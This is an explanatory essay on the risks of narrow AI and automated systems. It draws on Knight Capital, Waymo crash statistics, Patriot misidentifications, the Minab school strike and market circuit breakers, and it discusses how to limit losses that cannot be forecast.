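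Two accidents at Knight Capital show the same problem on a small scale. The firm lost about 60 times more in August 2012 than it had from a test-data mistake ten months earlier, and the size of the earlier loss would not have suggested that a later one could be so large.

A heavy tail is an assumption for AI systems, because no public record contains enough losses from narrow AI, with reliable monetary amounts, to fit one. The assumption is reasonable for systems whose failures can last for an unknown time, reach an unknown number of people or spread to other systems, because these uncertainties multiply. It is less reasonable for a classifier that affects one patient at a time, unless hundreds of hospitals use the same faulty classifier. The bank data include software failures but also many other kinds of loss, so their exponents may not apply to AI systems.

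### Failures that nobody listed

Engineers often estimate risk by listing the ways a system could fail and adding up their estimated probabilities. The total leaves out any failure that isn't on the list, and stress tests of medical classifiers have the same limitation.

Littlewood and Strigini found this gap in more rigorous methods too. Engineers can calculate a product's reliability from the reliability of its parts, but they usually take the model of how the parts interact from the design, so anything the designers overlooked is also missing from the model. A mathematical proof that software is correct applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

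In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis were designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. With so many lights out, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in junctions and blocked traffic. Testing one car at one junction could not have exposed this problem, because the queue formed when much of the fleet asked for help at once.

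In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of failures. If a record of 100 failures includes 15 kinds that have each happened once, there is about a 15% chance that the next will be of a new kind. This works only if the mix of failures stays the same, and a software update or a new group of users can change it. The method also doesn't estimate how bad the new kind of failure will be.

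### Counting incidents without counting uses

Public collections of incidents can help developers find failures they would not have thought of, but they are a poor guide to how often failures happen. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, and most incident databases record only the failures. If reports about hiring software double in a year, the software may have become worse, twice as many employers may have bought it, or journalists may have become more interested.

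US data on self-driving cars have this problem because companies must report crashes to the federal government, but not how far their cars drove. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an attempt by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that US insurers fund, to use these reports. Its researchers found 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024 in which the automated system was driving. They judged that a person would typically have reported only 159 of these (22%) to the police. Of those 159, 89 involved Waymo, 50 its then competitor Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies.

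These counts don't show which company's cars were safest. Zoox had far fewer crashes than Waymo, but it may also have driven far fewer miles. Waymo was the only company that published its driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for the others. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues make the same complaint about the federal data in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* and urge other companies to publish their mileage. They work for Waymo, which would probably benefit from the comparison, but they are right that a crash rate can't be calculated from crash counts alone.

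Because incident databases rely on journalists, they can also misstate the severity of failures, in either direction. Large losses may be overrepresented, but a fault that takes a little money from each of a million customers may never be recorded, even if the total loss is larger. A curve fitted to these records would partly reflect which failures get news coverage.

### Why insurers worry about claims that arrive together

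Some insurers, whose business is pricing risk, have begun to avoid covering AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that three large insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities related to AI. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI, which would include narrow systems. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, also made new optional exclusions available. These apply to generative AI, so they would not obviously affect a claim about a scan classifier or a trading program.

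The insurers are concerned partly about the size of losses, but more about many claims arising at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could pay for a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

Correlated errors create the same problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the claims are independent, $130 million will cover almost any year. If one shared fault would trigger them all, the insurer will owe $10 billion in one year out of a hundred on average, and many years without claims could make the business look very profitable until then.

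The exclusions are not evidence that such a loss is likely. An insurer may exclude a risk because it has too little data to price it, or because it wants to sell that cover separately, as many have done with cyberattacks. Some companies do insure AI, including Munich Re, a German reinsurer that has sold cover for the performance of AI models since 2018. A policy for one well-tested model, with a capped payout, is much easier to price than a promise to cover any loss AI might cause thousands of customers at once.

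### 275 million miles

Self-driving cars are a good test of this pessimism, because fatal crashes are rare and one company has published a very large record. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as people. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died, or about 1.09 for every 100 million miles. The rule of three then gives:

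**3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles**

A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death before its developer could say with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. This would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. If the fleet's death rate were similar to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

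Waymo has almost reached the smaller figure. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to its own safety data. Counting crashes regardless of fault, Waymo reports 82% fewer that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The published figures imply about 3 crashes in the serious category, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the margin of error is wide, but the reduction in serious crashes is still between about 85% and 99%.

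This is strong evidence, and the company could collect it because serious injuries are much more common than deaths. IIHS provides some independent support. It examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles, up to the end of 2024, and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer crashes that caused injuries. The results varied between cities, from 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage data and had to judge which crashes a person would have reported.

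Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average for human drivers includes old cars and distracted drivers, so new cars with expensive sensors ought to do better. Comparing Waymo with that average is the right way to judge whether its service has reduced injuries, but it doesn't show that the software drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo partly answers the objection by citing a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent models.

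The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo accepts that it doesn't yet have enough miles for a meaningful comparison. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would give an upper bound of about 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, just below the 2024 national rate of 1.20 that Scanlon and colleagues cite. But at least two people died in crashes involving a Waymo car in 2025, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona. In both crashes, another vehicle ran into the Waymo car. Two deaths would raise the upper bound to about 2.3, nearly twice the national rate. The national rate is also an imperfect standard because it includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets in places with little snow.

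A test with no failures can be weak evidence of safety. Waymo (2026) reported no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 over the same distance. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would still have had about a 30% chance of having no serious crashes.

The total also combines many versions of the software. A new version might behave differently in rare situations, so strictly speaking its mileage starts at zero. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so a single version would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles, and the company could not change it during that time. Waymo replies that researchers often pool versions, and even manufacturers, when they study a safety technology such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the benefit so far, but less reasonable for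 predicting what the next update will do.

Crash rates also leave out failures that affect a whole fleet. Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars run the same company's software, so they can fail together, whereas human drivers mostly make separate mistakes. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University cited by Infobae, argues that dashboards of combined statistics can obscure unusual cases and embarrassing traffic jams. The San Francisco power cut would add little to a count of injuries, but it could have mattered a great deal if the cars had blocked ambulances during a larger emergency. Millions of ordinary miles provide useful evidence about ordinary crashes, but they may include only one or two events like the power cut.

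### How much other evidence can add

Engineers judge a car or an aircraft by more than its test results. They also consider how similar products have performed, simulate dangerous situations and reason about the causes of failure. Waymo assesses each new version of its software in this way before releasing it, and presents the mileage data as a check on that process.

Simulation can supply many more dangerous situations than a road test. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The software also doesn't drink or get distracted, which is a good reason, apart from the mileage data, to expect fewer deaths.

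A set of crashes that people caused can't include the new kinds of crashes that software might cause. A simulator also depends on its designers' assumptions about how cars, sensors and pedestrians behave. Running it a billion times reduces the effect of chance on the result but doesn't correct a wrong assumption.

The drop in serious injuries is probably better evidence about deaths, because many of the same situations cause both. But if Waymo had cut deaths by the same 95%, the national rate would imply about 0.16 deaths in its 271 million miles, and the chance of two or more would be about 1%. This comparison is rough, because the national rate isn't specific to the roads Waymo uses. It still suggests that Waymo may have reduced deaths by less than serious injuries, perhaps because even a perfect driver can't always avoid being hit.

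Littlewood and Strigini model how prior knowledge and testing combine. In the simplest version, prior knowledge acts like extra hours of testing without a failure. Suppose engineers have good reason to believe, before any test, that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, they can give it an even chance of running for 1,001,000 hours. Nearly all of their confidence comes from the earlier belief, so the result is only as reliable as the reasons for that belief.

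In traditional engineering, those reasons can be very good. A designer can make a bridge much stronger than it needs to be, or change one part of a proven engine and leave the rest alone. Littlewood and Strigini thought that both methods worked less well for software, because a small change in input can completely change the output and software often has no equivalent of extra strength. A company's record of good products is also weaker evidence than one might expect. If ten earlier projects all met a very high standard and nothing else is known, the next one still has about an 8% chance of falling short by their formula.

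Machine learning makes it harder to build on a proven design, because retraining can change all of a model's weights at once. A developer can recover some of the benefit of a proven design by surrounding the model with simpler parts. For example, an engineer can check that a separate program rejects any trading order above a fixed size, even though they can't prove that the trading model will never choose a terrible order. That check would support a strong claim about the largest single order, even if the model's failure rate remained unknown.

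## Whether a narrow system could cause a catastrophe

A fixed limit on the size of a trading order limits how much one order can lose. The damage from a false warning of a nuclear attack has no such limit, because it depends on how people respond.

A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least tens of thousands of people, or does damage of comparable scale that a society cannot repair within a generation. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but this one excludes nearly all the harms described so far. Knight Capital lost $460 million, but the stock market opened as usual the next day. The Myanmar army's campaign against the Rohingya may well qualify, but nobody knows how much of the violence Facebook's ranking caused.

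Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three even worse outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. A war that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe but not any of these.

### The argument and what it requires

The argument that a narrow system could cause a catastrophe has four premises:

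1. The system controls an action with serious consequences, or strongly influences the people who take it.
2. The effects spread through connections that already exist, such as power lines or military alliances.
3. The barriers that should stop the spread fail together or act too late.
4. Nobody can undo the damage.

None of this requires software that can do many tasks or intends harm. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even limited systems can be hard to control if people use them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. But they insist that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not support the whole pathway. An account of a catastrophe has to explain what starts it, how it spreads, why each barrier fails and why recovery is impossible. A faulty medical classifier is evidence that software makes mistakes, but not that the mistakes would spread beyond the hospital.

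People can also deliberately misuse narrow tools, though *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) found some malicious intent in only 8 of 92 recorded AI incidents.

### Power that people give to software

Williams and Yampolskiy hold that current AI can do harm only through the power people directly give it, which is a good objection to the first premise. A chess program cannot start a war, no matter what bugs it has, and a government that wants to avoid an accidental missile launch can refuse to let software launch missiles.

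But people have already given narrow systems a great deal of power, and Williams and Yampolskiy do not find the limit reassuring. Building on normal accident theory, they look for the causes of accidents in the interactions between software, operators and organisations. They consider autonomous weapons especially dangerous because a machine designed to kill can do far more damage in an accident than one that is harmful only when it malfunctions.

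The Patriot air-defence system is an early example. A Patriot battery combines a radar, a computer and missile launchers, and is designed only to identify and destroy incoming aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US battery's software classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April, the system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles destroyed the jet and killed its pilot.

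A British inquiry into the first incident found that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The crews therefore trusted the system partly because they were trained to, unlike the radiologists who showed automation bias when reading mammograms. The Army had a reason to train them this way, since a crew that hesitates over a real missile may die.

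The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the war. Patriots shot down two coalition aircraft, or about one per 20,000 flights, which would be an excellent error rate for a medical classifier. But the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of their 11 targets, or 18%, were friendly. The share was this high because enemy missiles were rare compared with friendly flights, just as pneumonia was rare among the outpatients in Indiana.

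Software can also influence actions it does not control. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. The data came from new Soviet satellites that detected the heat of missile engines. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he already doubted the new system. Ground radar showed no missiles. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

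Petrov could not have launched anything himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation, so it is unclear how close the alarm came to causing a war. The incident does show that a single-purpose warning system can give the people who must respond a false reason to start a nuclear war.

The peaceful outcome is also only weak evidence that such alarms are safe. Even if there had been ten similar alarms and no war, the chance of war per alarm could still be as high as about 26%, by the same statistics as for a test without failures.

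### How a local error spreads

Most software failures affect one organisation or one place. The Patriot incidents killed three people but did not start a wider conflict, because both aircraft belonged to allies who quickly understood what had happened. A sceptic can reasonably say that the world can recover from nearly every mistake of this kind.

On 14 August 2003, alarm software stopped working at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. The operators did not realise that it had failed, or that overloaded power lines were sagging into trees and shutting down. About two hours later, outages spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario within minutes, and about 50 million people lost power. The alarm software was not AI and did not direct the spread. The outages could move between regions because engineers had built the grid to share electricity.

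In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes a possible military equivalent of the 2010 Flash Crash, which he calls a "flash war". Autonomous weapons on opposing sides react to each other and escalate a conflict before their commanders can stop them. In 2010 a stock exchange could pause trading for everyone, but no one has similar authority over two hostile armies.

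For example, suppose two groups of armed drones meet at a disputed border, and each answers every shot with an average of *k* shots of its own. If *k* is 0.8, one accidental shot leads to a total of about five before the exchange dies out. If *k* is 1.5 and each reply takes two seconds, the twentieth reply, 40 seconds later, consists of more than 3,300 shots. As with the selling program in 2010, *k* depends partly on other people's software, and neither side can test its drones against the enemy's beforehand.

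In this hypothetical case, the drones would soon run out of ammunition, and political leaders would then have to decide whether to continue. A flash war would become a catastrophe only if those leaders mistook the fighting for a deliberate attack, or if one side had connected far more destructive weapons to the same system. Scharre's argument is therefore much better evidence that a border clash could start by accident than that it would grow into a major war.

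### Barriers that rely on the same information

Governments and companies usually put several checks between a software error and a disaster. If four reviewers each miss one wrong target in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one wrong target in 10,000 would get past all four. This is the best reason to doubt that the checks would all fail together.

But reviewers who rely on the same information make correlated errors. An imagery specialist, a lawyer and a commander who all trust a target record that is ten years out of date may approve the target for the same reason, and adding a fourth reviewer who relies on that record will hardly help. Petrov was a useful check on the satellite warning because his reasons for doubting it did not come from the satellites.

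Barriers can also weaken gradually. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "practical drift", in which staff slowly depart from written procedures because the shortcuts seem to work. The organisation may appear safe for years. If an emergency then requires staff to act quickly and in close coordination, they may find that the checks they were relying on are gone.

### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Amnesty International put the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed.

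The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. By 2016, satellite images showed a barrier between the two and a separate school entrance. An intelligence analyst recorded the change in 2019. But according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, the analyst used a tool that was not connected to the official target database, which still listed the building as a military site.

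The Pentagon's targeting platform also contained alerts to recheck old records, according to a July CNN report cited in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Commanders set the alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, and much of the information behind the opening strikes was over ten years old.

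The Pentagon had still not released its findings on the Iran school strike by late November 2026, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The public account therefore depends on anonymous officials. In October, Bloomberg reported that investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike, in an article The Straits Times ran as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

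The AI is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, then helps staff choose targets and weapons. US forces used it in an opening campaign that struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

Maven is a borderline case of a narrow system. It has one job, targeting, but that job includes many tasks, and the system uses Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude. Accounts of Claude's role differ. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) says Claude ranks targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

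### Whether AI was to blame

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials say the mistake came from people who built and maintained the target lists. The US military had compiled those lists over decades. It used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, and the base in Minab was neither. Santoro argues that a person consulting the same database would have reached the same conclusion. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

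The public evidence supports the view that the error began in the database, which was wrong before anyone used Maven to plan the strike. No public evidence shows that the software misread an image or decided on its own to attack a school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. If so, the software may only have passed on what the database contained.

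But Albergotti and Santoro wrote before Bloomberg reported the investigators' concern about over-reliance. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's investigation, reports that some military staff expected Maven to notice outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Planners also had only days to assess more than 1,000 possible targets. The wrong label passed through reviews by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and confidence in it stayed high.

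AI could therefore have contributed without making a mistake of its own. Staff who believed the software would catch an outdated record had less reason to check it themselves. The software also made it practical to plan far more strikes at once, which left less time for each. Santoro's comparison doesn't address this effect. A person with the same database might have misclassified the school. But without Maven, the military might have attacked fewer places that day and left a low-priority site for later, when someone could have checked it.

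Officials have not disclosed enough to tell whether that would have happened. Overworked people also make such mistakes without modern AI. In 1988, the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies current military tasks can speed up the same error.

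Minab is strong evidence that several barriers can fail for the same reason, but weaker evidence that software had a decisive influence. The direct damage was also confined to one site, although the same kind of error could have affected others. If 1% of 1,000 target records were wrong in this way, striking all 1,000 in a single day would hit ten places that should not have been targets.

### Damage that nobody can undo

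Societies have recovered from very large disasters. Most people who lost power in the 2003 blackout had it back within about two days, and share prices recovered from the Flash Crash within the hour. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone, because people live in many places and some would adapt. Anyone who argues that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain why no one would survive anywhere.

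This is a serious problem for claims that a narrow system could end humanity, but a catastrophe requires much less. A false warning that led to a nuclear attack on a few large cities could kill millions of people within hours. The weapons would cause nearly all of the destruction, and the software would contribute the false warning, like the one Soviet satellites produced in 1983.

The argument that a narrow system could cause a catastrophe is therefore convincing, at least for systems that people connect to weapons of this kind. It is much less convincing for a scan classifier, whose mistakes have no obvious way to spread. No narrow system's error is known to have led to a catastrophe, and the cases that stopped short of one provide little basis for estimating a probability. The heavy-tailed losses that banks record don't help, because a curve fitted to fraud and accounting errors cannot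 predict how often a false alarm would start a war.

### Ordinary safety practice

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, are more optimistic about accidents in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and to contain accidents with methods that have worked for other technologies, including monitoring, fail-safes and regulation. They think companies have a reason to be careful, because a company with a poor safety record can lose its customers or its permission to operate.

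Self-driving cars provide some support. Albergotti notes that Uber's autonomous driving programme shut down after a single accident, and that a similar incident ended Cruise's robotaxi service in San Francisco. Waymo, which has published much better safety results, has kept expanding. But this kind of pressure works best when the public can see a failure and the failure harms the company. It worked poorly for the people Michigan's software falsely accused of fraud, because they could not take their claims to a competing benefits agency.

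Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument doesn't cover the most plausible routes to a sudden catastrophe. The Minab strike is a reason for caution about extending their argument to military AI, because the US military had largely stopped funding a safety practice it already had. According to The New Indian Express, US Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no member of the team reviewed the school site before the strike.

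### Smaller harms that accumulate

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that most discussion focuses on a single decisive event and neglects a slower route to catastrophe. Manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms from AI could each be survivable but gradually weaken the institutions a society needs in a crisis. The society might then collapse after a shock it could once have absorbed. Narrow systems could contribute to this process even if none of them controlled a weapon.

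Societies repair damage, but small harms can still build up to a collapse if the repair is too slow. Suppose that small harms add one unit of damage to a country's institutions each year, and that the country repairs a fixed share of the accumulated damage. If it repairs 20% a year, the damage levels off at 5 units. If it repairs only 5%, the damage rises towards 20. With the same new harm each year, a country that would collapse at 10 units survives if it repairs 20% a year but collapses in the fourteenth year if it repairs 5%.

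Kasirzadeh's hypothesis therefore depends heavily on how quickly institutions recover, and nobody has measured this in a way that could test the hypothesis. The evidence about individual systems is mixed. Disturbances in Zillow's price estimates faded within months, whereas X's algorithm also changed what people saw in their chronological feeds. But the X experiment was too short to show whether such changes build up over decades or disappear as people's interests change.

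## Limiting losses that cannot be forecast

Nobody at Knight Capital could have forecast how much the firm would lose in August 2012, but the firm could have limited the loss. If it had connected the $2 million limit on its account to its order system, the buying would have stopped within seconds. A company can cap its losses without knowing how likely a failure of each size is, which it would need to know for a forecast. It only needs to know how much damage the system can do before something stops it.

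A cap also makes the remaining loss easier to predict. Take the heavy-tailed losses described earlier, where the smallest incident costs $10,000 and a record of 100 incidents leaves α anywhere between about 0.96 and 1.44. If something stops every loss at a ceiling L, the average loss becomes:

**average = m + [m / (α − 1)] × [1 − (m / L)^(α − 1)]**

With a ceiling of $1 million, the results are:

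| α | Average without a cap | Average with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | No finite average | $61,000 |
| 1.2 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| 1.44 | $33,000 | $30,000 |

With the cap, the highest plausible average is only about twice the lowest, but the cap has to work every time. If it fails at random in one incident out of ten, the average in the first row is infinite again.

The practical ways to cap a loss work by limiting how many decisions the system makes, how much harm each error can do, or how long the system runs before someone stops it, not by making the software more accurate.

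### Releasing a system to a few people first

Gradual release reduces the number of people a defect affects before the developer finds it. The developer gives a new version to a small share of users, looks for problems and extends the release only if none appear. Suppose a service has 100 million users, and a new version has a defect that affects 1 in 10,000 users a day. If the developer finds the defect after three days, it will have affected 30,000 people in a full release, compared with 300 in a release to 1% of users.

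In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers around the world at once, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, which was too late for many airlines and hospitals. It has since introduced staged releases for this kind of update. But releasing a security fix in stages is also risky. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, points out in *Agents of change* (2026) that attackers can study a published fix to find the weakness it repairs, then exploit it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

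The figure of 300 assumes the developer still finds the defect in three days. Suppose one affected person in a thousand complains, and the developer investigates after 30 complaints. After a full release, ten complaints arrive each day, so the investigation starts after three days. After a release to 1%, one complaint arrives every ten days. The thirtieth arrives after 300 days, by which time the defect has affected 30,000 people, as many as in the full release. A small release therefore needs closer monitoring than a large one.

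A small release can miss rare defects, and a short one misses harms that develop slowly. The feed that showed people reminders to sleep was still raising late-night viewing two months later, which a three-day test could not have measured. Other harms arise only when most people use a system. If 10,000 drivers an hour pass a junction and a navigation app sends 1% of them down a side street, the street may cope with the extra 100 cars, but it would not cope with all 10,000. Releasing the new version to everyone in one town can expose this problem, because people who share the same roads then use it together. A trading program that is dangerous only when most firms use it is harder to test this way, because there is no separate small market that behaves like the whole one.

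### Limits on size and speed

A limit on the size of a transaction reduces the harm per error, and a limit on speed reduces the number of decisions made before someone can intervene. These limits are also useful outside finance. Michigan's benefit agency could have allowed its software to make 100 fraud accusations, then checked a sample before allowing any more. The software would have been just as inaccurate, but someone would have checked its work before it could falsely flag more than 20,000 cases.

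Some evidence from financial markets suggests that speed matters separately from size. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) compares two waves of selling in British government bonds. In autumn 2022, pension funds and insurers sold heavily within a single week, and the market functioned so badly that the Bank intervened. In spring 2026, after war began in the Middle East, hedge funds sold about twice as much over a month, and the market kept working. The 2022 sales were therefore about twice as fast by value. The comparison doesn't directly involve AI, and speed wasn't the only difference. Some hedge funds were buying in 2026 while others sold, and parts of the market had become more resilient since 2022.

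A limit fails if nothing enforces it, as at Knight. It can also fail when every firm obeys its own limit. If 100 firms are each allowed to sell $40 million of futures, together they can sell $4 billion, almost as much as the fund company sold before the 2010 crash. A speed limit also delays good decisions, so a missile-defence crew can't wait ten minutes before each launch.

### Trading halts after 2010

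An automatic halt shortens the time a failure can run. Within weeks of the Flash Crash, US exchanges began to pause trading in individual shares after sharp price moves. In 2013 they started to replace these pauses with a system of price bands called "limit up–limit down". For most large companies' shares, the band extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes, and exchanges may not execute trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. A share that has averaged $100 therefore can't suddenly trade at $50. But the band moves with the average, so a slower fall can continue.

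Regulators also changed the rule for halting trading across the whole stock market. The old rule required the Dow Jones index to fall at least 10%, and it fell less than that in the Flash Crash. Under the new rule, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The S&P 500 was down 8.6% at its worst in May 2010, so the same fall would now trigger a halt if it happened before 3:25 p.m. After that, only the 20% threshold applies.

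The Covid pandemic triggered the first four of these halts within ten days in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. This is weak evidence, since nobody can observe the same days without a halt and the exchanges were judging their own safeguard. The index closed below the 7% mark on three of the four days, but the halts could still have worked, because the bad news about the pandemic was real and a halt is not supposed to keep prices up.

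China introduced a circuit breaker on 1 January 2016 that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both thresholds on the first trading day and again on the fourth, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that night. They blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors who expect a halt rush to sell while they still can. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen, using a mathematical model in which the prospect of a halt makes prices more volatile and the threshold more likely to be reached.

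Chinese shares had already been falling, so the halts may have hastened the selling without being its main cause. Their design probably made the selling worse. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next day. In the United States the equivalent gap is 13 points, with another short halt in between. The evidence is stronger for short halts with widely spaced thresholds than for halts in general.

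Halting trading in individual shares can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, the price bands led to nearly 1,300 trading pauses in about 470 US shares and funds. Arbitrageurs struggled to keep each fund's price in line with the shares it held while trading in some of those shares was halted.

### Kill switches and the Bank of England's herding tests

A kill switch turns off particular programs, unlike a trading halt, which stops everyone. Since 2018, EU rules have required trading firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. Such a switch can stop further damage at one firm but can't reverse completed trades. In 2026, the Bank of England began to consider whether a whole market might need something similar for AI.

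The Bank of England's main concern is herding, where many programs react to the same event in the same way. Bruce (2026) reports in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* that Breeden told members of Parliament in April that the Bank would test for herding that could make a sell-off worse. The Bank was responding to a parliamentary committee that had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has since raised the same concern.

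The tests are part of a collaboration with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. According to BIS's *Project Logos*, researchers put agents based on large language models in a simulated market and compare them with programs that follow fixed rules. They want to learn what makes the agents act alike, whether acting alike amplifies a shock, and which interventions change the agents' behaviour. The agents use general-purpose models, but each has the narrow job of managing a portfolio. The project began in June 2026, and the Bank was still working on it in November.

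Before firms adopt a design, a simulation of this kind could reveal that its agents herd. It could not establish that real firms' agents will behave safely, because firms will use different models and instructions, and will change them. The simulated fund investors described earlier behaved very differently depending on whether they used Q-learning or language models.

In her June speech, Breeden said the simulations could explore circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She proposed no specific rules, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). By the end of September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch, as Popowicz reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026).

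The main objection is that switching off many programs at once can worsen a fall in prices by removing buyers. Suppose investors have placed orders to sell 1.2 million shares and to buy 1 million, or 1.2 shares for sale for each one wanted. AI programs placed 500,000 of the sell orders and 600,000 of the buy orders. If a regulator switches the programs off, 700,000 shares remain for sale but buyers want only 400,000, and the ratio rises to 1.75. The switch would help if the programs were mostly selling, but the regulator would have only seconds to find that out.

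Regulators' staff found that during the 2010 flash crash, many firms' trading systems paused automatically when prices moved sharply. Each pause protected one firm, but together they left individual shares with very few buyers. Halting the whole market avoids this problem because nobody can sell while the buyers are away. A less drastic kill switch could block only orders that increase a program's positions, so that the program could still close them.

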